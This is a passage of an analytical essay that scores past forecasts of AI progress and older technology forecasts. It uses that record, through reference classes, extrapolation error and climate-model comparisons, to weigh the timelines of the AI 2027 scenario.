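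The apparent success of simple extrapolation here depends on the starting point. Within a month of the benchmark's release, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Starting from 24%, the same method gives only 55% for September 2026. Epoch AI's analyst instead overestimated progress. Impressed by o3, he expected in May 2025 that the score would be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and he later said that 75% would not have seemed unreasonable.

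Other forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 to survey experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025.

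Forecasts of time horizon were closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of the time horizon at an 80% success rate for the end of 2026. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and three for the public. The horizon was 1.5 hours when they answered. According to Todd, AI reached three hours in April. His own forecast was six hours, which he thought was on track in October.

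Revenue again exceeded expectations. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies, however, may be too high.

Even a forecaster with a good record can underestimate AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* that by early March her January forecast of time horizon seemed clearly too low.

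One widely quoted LEAP result will be hard to score. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that panelists had instead predicted how panelists would later classify the progress. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected 23% of panelists to call it rapid.

### Famous mathematics problems

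The largest errors were about mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a December 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. About 10% of those invited replied. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, adds that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

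Todd reports that these researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. His example is the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. On 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. A month later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, three of which it withdrew. The manuscripts included results on 90 of the 500 most important open problems by one ranking, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

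Later forecasts were less wrong. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). That is about 6% a year if the annual chance is constant, and OpenAI's model succeeded within roughly the first year. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027.

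Seventeen forecasters on Metaculus' question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. The question requires an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so it could resolve long after the problem is solved.

The researchers' other dates also suggest that 2054 was not a carefully considered estimate. Their median for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. Few respondents can have expected an AI that surpassed every mathematician to need another twelve years to solve a famous problem, though that is possible in principle. Their date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years after their date for every task, even though the two questions seem to describe almost the same event.

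Rethink Priorities scored shorter-term predictions about milestones from the 2016 survey in the same series. The predictions had a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

### Predictions that miss their deadlines

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them a year later. Of its 69 graded predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Many of the failed predictions came true later. In 2018, for example, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

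With half credit for partly correct predictions, the report scored 75% on the industry's products and behaviour, 63% on research, and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. This suggests that the timing of a scenario's economic and political steps is harder to predict than that of its technical ones. But the report had graded only four predictions on investment and four on geopolitics, so changing one miss to a hit in either category would raise that category's score to 63%. The report also gives no probabilities, so we can't tell from its overall hit rate whether its forecasts were overconfident.

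The record of AI company leaders also depends on how one scores predictions that come true late. Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled public forecasts as correct. The forecasts it marks wrong include AI writing 90% of code by 2025 and AI agents joining the workforce that year. Five forecasts are too few to judge anyone by, and the site deliberately picks the most prominent ones. Still, delays that seem small for one prediction add up in a scenario. Six consecutive steps would take three years at six months each, but nine years at 18 months each.

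### Capability without an economic boom

Forecasters who expected little change in the wider economy did better. In early 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably continue much as normal for a while, and most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Both have stayed near trend, although employment has fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

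This tests some conditional forecasts that would otherwise still be void. Suppose someone said in 2024 that economic output would accelerate sharply once AI could solve famous mathematics problems and complete software tasks that take people several hours. AI can now do both, and output hasn't accelerated. The forecast has failed if it gave a deadline that has passed, but if it gave no deadline, its defenders can still say the effect is late.

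A few respondents to the 2025 survey came close to making such a forecast. According to Epoch AI, some who expected more than 5% of Americans to call technology the top problem thought AI would disrupt the job market. Benchmark scores mostly rose as expected or faster, but the disruption and surge in concern did not follow.

Other conditional forecasts remain untested. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected only slightly faster growth even with rapid AI progress, and the rise in unemployment in *AI 2027* isn't due until October 2027.

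AI revenue has mostly grown with capability as predicted, but it is still too small to noticeably affect GDP by itself. AI would have a large effect only if customers gained much more from it than they pay for it.

There are two main explanations for why this hasn't shown up. One is that businesses may need years to change how they work, as they did with electricity, even if today's AI is already very useful. The other is that the effect is weak, either because AI does much worse on real work than on tests or because something else limits output.

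Both explanations fit the present figures because AI still assists with so little work. Todd puts the share at 5.7% at the end of 2025, compared with the 4% that most forecasters expected. The share of all working time that AI saves is:

time saved = share of work assisted × (1 − 1/speed-up)

The table compares a small speed-up with a large one. The 18% is the LEAP experts' forecast for American working hours in 2030, according to Portfolio, and the 50% is hypothetical.

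| Share of work that AI assists | Time saved if that work goes 10% faster | Time saved if it goes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| 18% | 1.6% | 9% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 25% |

The two cases in the first row differ by 2.4 percentage points, or less than one point a year over the three years after ChatGPT came out. Ordinary swings in productivity could easily hide a difference that small. If the share then rises to 18% over five years, the large speed-up saves a further 1.2 points a year and the small one saves only 0.2. That difference should be easier to see if workers use the time they save to produce more.

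Data on individual firms could settle the question sooner. If the problem is delay, firms that adopted AI early should pull ahead of similar firms in output per worker, and their lead should keep growing even without a newer model. If the effect is weak, even heavy users should gain little. If firms gain only when they switch to a better model, the older AI probably wasn't good enough for the work. The flat revenue per worker at the 493 companies mentioned earlier can't distinguish these cases, because it combines heavy users with firms that barely use AI.

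Suppose a forecaster initially considers a quick effect, a delayed effect and a weak effect equally likely. They put the chance of seeing no acceleration by the end of 2026 at 20% if the effect is quick, 90% if it is delayed and 100% if it is weak. If there is no acceleration by then, the probability of a quick effect falls from 33% to 10%, while that of a delayed effect rises to 43% and that of a weak one to 48%. So far, the evidence is therefore mostly against people who expected fast results. If there is still no acceleration by 2030, and the forecaster had put the chances of that at 5%, 30% and 100% respectively, the probability of a delayed effect falls to 22%. Anyone who attributes the present figures to a delay should therefore say how long they expect it to last.

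A long delay would make economic growth a poor early warning of superintelligence. If the effect is weak because AI can't do real work, as Naam's data suggest, that would be evidence against early superintelligence. It would be much weaker evidence if regulation or a shortage of equipment is holding output back.

### Whose long-term forecasts to trust

The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant relationship between participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates, and all the correlations were close to zero. Checking who was right about 2025 may therefore not help readers decide whose forecasts for 2035 to believe.

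Epoch AI's comparison gave a similar result. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. This difference is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). One reason may be that people with long timelines don't always expect slow progress on benchmarks. Some think that benchmark results are weak evidence of when AI will be able to do everything else.

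The tournament was also a weak test of insight into AI. Many of its resolved questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

The experts did clearly better on the four AI results, giving each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that would count the same surprise several times. If one ratio of about 3 captures most of the evidence, an observer who had trusted both groups equally should now give about 75% of the weight to the experts' view of the pace of AI. This doesn't show that the experts are also right about extinction.

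Experts may also expect faster progress in whatever field they study. The climate experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts' optimism made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture, which may partly explain why experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

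Combining forecasts worked better than trying to pick the right forecaster. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but no more accurate than extending the trend. A trend and a crowd's median are probably the best guides available to the next step in a scenario, such as a benchmark score or a revenue figure, but neither helps much in judging a link that has never been tested.

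More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour if he does, but only about 1.1 in the superforecasters' favour if he doesn't, which would be very weak evidence for trusting them over the experts.

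## What the record of older technology forecasts and projections can show

Most long-range forecasts about AI can't be checked yet, but many older technology forecasts were for 2000 or 2020, and researchers have since checked them. The results give a rough starting probability for the dated predictions in a scenario. They provide much less evidence about whether one step in the scenario leads to another, which climate scientists and resource modellers have better ways of testing.

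### How often old forecasts came true

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the scenario planner Herman Kahn and his coauthor Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 (a baffling one). About 45% had an average grade of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. In computing and communications, about 80% of the forecasts were accurate, compared with about half or less in every other field. The panel rated the forecast of widespread business use of computers well and the forecast of human hibernation poorly.

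Albright's explanation is that computing and communications equipment had been getting cheaper and more capable for years by 1967, so forecasters could extend an existing trend.

About 45% of the innovations on Kahn and Wiener's main list came true, far fewer than they expected. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that they said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. They also gave a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, with odds that imply probabilities between 17% and 83%, so the innovations on the main list should have had probabilities above 83%.

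Forecasts of military technology seem to have a better record. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 statements about 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including one novel. They asked ten senior US Army scientists to score the statements. A statement scored 1 if any developed country had a fully tested system, a product on sale or an experimental system in use, and the scientists could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76. Statements about information technologies, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, and those about physical technologies, such as guns and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

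This standard is lenient, because a working system can exist for years before many people use it. A forecast of AI that could replace programmers would meet the standard on the day a company demonstrated such a system, whatever happened to hiring. Kott and Perconti also admit they didn't count important technologies that the forecasters failed to predict.

Studies that check dates find much lower success rates. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 300 forecasts. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years off. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

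Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to forecasts at least ten years ahead, on subjects from technology to population. The team found 761 forecasts specific enough to check and could establish the outcomes of 435. About 35% succeeded, with rates of 37% for technology and 18% for the economy. The overall rate hardly varied with the horizon, from 34% at ten years to 37% beyond 20 years.

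The 30% rule allows a bigger error for a longer forecast, which makes the steady success rate less impressive. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at 30 years. Forecasters did nearly three times as well as chance at ten years, but only slightly better than chance at the longest horizons.

Mullins also concluded that every forecasting method beat random guessing, but the statistical test could only detect methods that were worse than guessing. Forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 21% for random guesses. The test didn't show that these forecasts were worse than guesses, but that isn't evidence that they were better.

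### Why the scores are hard to interpret

The same list of predictions can get very different scores. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and including another 12 that were off by only a year or two. A stricter check of the list that Diamandis cited gives about 7%.

Kurzweil often overstated how fast a trend was moving and then assumed that it would accelerate. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the annual increase would be more than a year. The actual increase was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. *AI 2027* also depends on a trend accelerating, so its readers should check both the current rate and the reason for expecting it to increase.

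Luke Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy, but concluded that it was hard to learn much from exercises of this kind. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet could have fulfilled this prediction in any of several decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Other forecasts are precise, but nobody collected the data needed to check them.

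Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so their success rates don't show whether they were overconfident. Their forecasts usually can't be compared with a simple baseline, so a forecaster could score well by choosing easy questions. Nobody seems to have planned to check the forecasts from even the best-known exercises, so forecasters had little reason to be careful.

Comparisons between methods are especially weak because nobody assigned the methods at random. Nearly all of Mullins's expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so their low score might reflect that report rather than expert forecasting in general. Muehlhauser also objected that the study treats every forecast as a prediction of when something will first happen. For example, a 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level in 2000 was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005. The forecast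 would still count as a success, because the 30% rule accepts any year from 1992 to 2008.

Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study. That seems right for its ranking of methods, but the overall success rates still help rule out extreme confidence. Neither study that checked dates supports expecting 90% of a scenario's technical steps to happen on time.

These studies left out conditional predictions, which is a more serious problem for scenarios. Mullins excluded forecasts like "because of X, Y will happen" as impossible to verify. Kott and Perconti rewrote forecasts such as "possible if research on Z succeeds" as plain statements that the technology would be available. Even a perfect record in these studies would therefore be weak evidence that a forecaster understands why one event leads to another.

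### Turning a record into a starting probability

A reference class is a group of past cases similar enough to a new forecast for their success rate to serve as a starting point. For example, *AI 2027* predicted in April 2025 that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027. That was 23 months ahead, so the 30% rule allows an error of about seven months either way, from August 2026 to October 2027. The success rate of a suitable reference class would have given a reader in April 2025 a starting probability that the coder would arrive in that window.

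| Reference class | Success rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Military information technologies | 87% | Average credit for a working system by 2020 |
| Kahn and Wiener on computing and communications | 80% | The innovation arrived by 2000 |
| Extrapolations of measured trends (Mullins) | 49% | Within 30% of the horizon |
| Technology forecasts up to ten years ahead (Fye) | 38% | Within 30% of the horizon |
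| Scenarios and gaming (Mullins) | 31% | Within 30% of the horizon |
| Expert opinion (Mullins) | 17% | Within 30% of the horizon |
| Kurzweil, strictly scored | 7% | The prediction came true as written |

The superhuman coder arguably belongs in all seven classes, whose figures range from 7% to 87%. Some of this range comes from differences in scoring rules, which a reader can partly correct for.

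Suppose that 80 of every 100 forecasts like Kahn and Wiener's on computing came true, but 25 of those 80 were obvious when written and another 15 were so vague that they could hardly fail. Removing these 40 leaves 40 successes out of 60 forecasts, or 67%. The 25 and 15 are guesses, which a reader who knows the list could replace with actual counts.

That 67% is still mostly about whether something happens, and the scenario also says when. Mullins's counts make it possible to separate the two:

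| Method | Happened at all by the time of the study | Happened near the predicted date | Share of events that happened that were on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating measured trends | 67% | 49% | 73% |
| Judging trends without measurements | 69% | 42% | 60% |
| Models | 59% | 38% | 65% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 50% | 31% | 63% |
| Expert opinion | 33% | 17% | 53% |
| All forecasts | 56% | 36% | 64% |

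If 67% is the chance that the superhuman coder arrives at all, and 64% is the chance that it arrives on time if it does arrive, the starting probability is 43%. This is much closer to the figures for the classes that used the 30% rule. Without Kurzweil, the range is now 17% to 49%.

About a third seems a reasonable starting estimate. A lower figure may be justified, because an AI that matches the best human coder is more ambitious than most of the technologies in these lists. The scenario's forecast of at least about 20% for superhuman coders by 2027 is well within the range. A sceptic could reply that the right comparison is with forecasts that assume accelerating progress, and that Kurzweil's 7% is the best guide to those. Kurzweil is only one forecaster, but the objection is fair, and statistics can't settle it. The reader has to judge whether the scenario's reasons for expecting acceleration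 are better than Kurzweil's were.

Predicting whether an event will happen and predicting when may require different sources. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In Mullins's counts, quantitative methods were also best at predicting when, but experts were worst on both questions. Nearly all the expert forecasts in those counts come from one report, so they are weak evidence against the earlier finding about experts.

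Studies also disagree about whether forecasters tend to predict dates that are too early. *Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post, gives the impression that futurists are good at judging what will be feasible but are often too optimistic about dates. Fye and Mullins both found that events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later. But they could measure timing errors only for events that had happened, which leaves out the most overoptimistic forecasts.

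Economic and social steps in a scenario should usually get a lower starting probability than technical ones. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and expertise in the field made no difference. A commenter on LessWrong gave the example of airships, which people foresaw long before one flew, although most of their predictions about how airships would be used, such as to capture cities, were wrong. By analogy, a reader should give less weight to *AI 2027*'s predictions about the job market than to its predictions about coding ability.

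### How errors grow with the horizon

Trend extrapolation has the best record in Mullins's study, and Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested it more directly in *How predictable is technological progress?* They used only the data available at past dates to forecast the later costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. The shocks never wear off, so a lucky year leaves the technology permanently ahead. In the simplest version, the average squared error is:

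K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes used to measure the trend, and K is the typical size of a shock. The first τ in the last bracket comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m comes from error in measuring the trend, and it is the larger term when the forecast covers more years than the data.

Real errors were larger than this formula predicts because years of fast progress tend to follow one another, so Farmer and Lafond added a correction. The table applies the corrected formula to their figures for transistors, whose cost fell by about 39% a year, and DRAM (computer memory), whose cost fell by about 36%. The error in years is how much earlier or later than forecast the cost would typically reach a given level.

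| Years ahead | Transistors, cost wrong by a factor of | Transistors, error in years | DRAM, cost wrong by a factor of | DRAM, error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 19 | 6.6 |

The choice of reference class matters here too. Both technologies are computer hardware and improved at similar rates, but DRAM costs were much more erratic. The error in years grows more slowly than the horizon, which is another reason long forecasts can do well under the 30% rule.

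These calculations use more than 35 years of data, but METR's time-horizon trend, on which *AI 2027* relied, covered only about six years in 2025. With six yearly changes instead of 37, the simple formula gives an error 1.4 times as large for a two-year forecast and 1.8 times as large for a ten-year forecast.

Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies were less predictable. On average, K was 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, measured in logarithms. If this relationship held for a time horizon that doubles every four months, a two-year forecast based on six years of data would typically be wrong by about 1.6 years. No technology in their data improved nearly that fast, so this estimate is only a rough guide. But it suggests that the superhuman coder could arrive in late 2028 without any unusual change in the trend.

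The real uncertainty is probably larger. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, and a forecaster can't know in advance which trends will last. Progress also tended to be slightly slower than predicted at horizons beyond about 11 years, though they had less data for those horizons.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts extrapolated from production and forecasts extrapolated from time usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount, so one is a poor check on the other. Two extrapolations of AI progress, one based on time and one on computing power, could likewise both be wrong even if they agree.

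### Separating a wrong input from a wrong model

McKitrick (2020) explains in a post that a climate projection has two parts. One is the climate model's response to a given amount of forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system. The other is a projection of future forcing, which depends on economic growth and emissions that the climate model doesn't predict. An error in either part can make the projection fail.

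*Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections from models published between 1970 and 2007. It compared projected warming with observed warming, first over time and then per unit of forcing. The second comparison is roughly equivalent to giving each old model the real emissions, without rerunning the models.

Suppose a climate model projected 1.2 degrees of warming from a three-unit rise in forcing, but forcing rose by only two units and the world warmed by 0.8 degrees. The projected warming was 50% too high because the modeller overestimated emissions, but the model was right that each unit of forcing would cause 0.4 degrees of warming.

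Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations on the simple comparison, and 14 were after the adjustment for forcing. Of the other three, two responded too strongly and one too weakly, according to the explainer blog *Simply put* (2023). The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) concluded that current models are probably right for mostly the right reasons. The adjusted comparison is better evidence for a conditional claim ("if forcing rises this much, temperatures rise that much") than any list of successful predictions, because it tests the link directly.

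The adjustment doesn't help someone who relied on the original forecast. A city that built sea walls for 1.2 degrees of warming still built them too high. The adjustment also works only because the modellers wrote down, before anyone knew the outcome, how much forcing they assumed.

### Scenarios that fit the same data

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller, used a computer model called World3 to project population, industry, food, resources and pollution under different assumptions. Several of its scenarios end in collapse this century. According to "Revisiting The Limits to Growth" (*Resilience*, 2021), Graham Turner later compared the projections with real data and found that the data most closely matched a scenario that ends in collapse.

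Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, repeated the comparison with newer data and four scenarios. In the two scenarios that fitted best, growth stops within about a decade and decline follows, but the decline is a collapse in only one of them. The scenario with the smallest declines fitted worst, although the differences in fit were rarely large and sometimes insignificant.

The data therefore support the model's account of the growth years much more than its account of what comes next. Scenarios that share a past must fit that past about equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them stays close to 1 until they diverge, even after fifty years of good agreement with the data.

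Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the parameters of the *Limits to Growth* model to fit recent data more closely, and the new version still projects overshoot and collapse in the coming decade. This shows that the collapse doesn't depend on the old parameter values. It is weaker evidence that a collapse is coming, because the new version keeps the equations that produced the collapse. A better test will be possible soon. According to a later article on Resilience, the projections show industrial output starting to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s.

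### The same tests for a superintelligence scenario

Computing power plays the same role in *AI 2027* as emissions do in a climate projection. Suppose a scenario assumes that a company's computing power will grow tenfold while its AI's time horizon doubles six times, but computing power grows only fivefold and the horizon doubles four times. On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold increase is 70% of a tenfold one, so the scenario implies about 4.2 doublings for that much growth. The four actual doublings are 95% of that number, so the main error was in the forecast of computing power. If computing power had grown tenfold as assumed, four doublings would be only 67% of the expected progress, and the error would be in the scenario's account of how computing power becomes ability.

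The actual grades for 2025 look more like the second case. Computing power grew mostly on pace, while progress across all the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted, so a shortage of chips can't explain most of the delay. The 2026 acceleration at Anthropic also seems to have come from something other than computing power, since METR found that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In both years, the scenario erred mainly in predicting how much progress companies would get from their chips.

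This test would be more precise if scenario authors published a table of expected abilities at several levels of computing power, without dates. Readers could then look up the row that matched the actual level.

The lesson from *The Limits to Growth* is to work out when rival scenarios diverge before treating a good fit as support for one of them. The table shows when the two versions of the *AI 2027* time-horizon forecast described earlier diverge. In one version the time horizon doubles every four months, and in the other the doublings get faster.

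| Date | Steady trend | Accelerating trend | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.4 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.05 |
| April 2026 | 4 hours | 6.4 hours | 1.6 |
| August 2026 | 8 hours | 25 hours | 3.1 |
| December 2026 | 16 hours | 185 hours | 12 |
| March 2027 | 27 hours | 2,400 hours | 88 |

The two trends differ by less than a factor of two for the first year, and a different choice of test tasks could easily hide that gap. Time-horizon data from 2025 were therefore almost no help in choosing between them, however well the data fitted *AI 2027*. By the end of 2026 the gap is large enough to see in METR's kind of test. It is still smaller than the more than 30-fold gap Naam found between such tests and real work at Google and OpenAI, so a measurement on one kind of task may not show which trend holds for the other.

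The climate method also becomes harder to apply as AI improves. Emissions depend mostly on things outside a climate model, but in *AI 2027* better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, and also invents better algorithms. Adjusting for computing power that AI helped to obtain therefore removes part of the effect the scenario predicted. This hardly matters early on, when AI contributes little to computing power or algorithms. Later, the scenario would need separate estimates of computing power with and without AI's help.

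None of the forecasts in these studies concerned a technology that could take over its own development. The nearest precedent is computing, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. Farmer and Lafond cite research finding that computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so the steady exponential trend they assume may be a good approximation only for 50 years or less. But people still did most of the research in computing, and each generation of machines took years to design and build.

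The success rates of older technology forecasts are most relevant to the steps before AI does most of the research, such as the superhuman coder. *AI 2027* allows nine months between that coder and superintelligence, and there is no reference class of past cases for that period. One could compare it with inventions in general, which would suggest much slower progress, or could argue that the usual delays came from human researchers and would disappear once AI replaced them. Old forecasts can't show which is right, because people were still doing the research in every case that has been scored.
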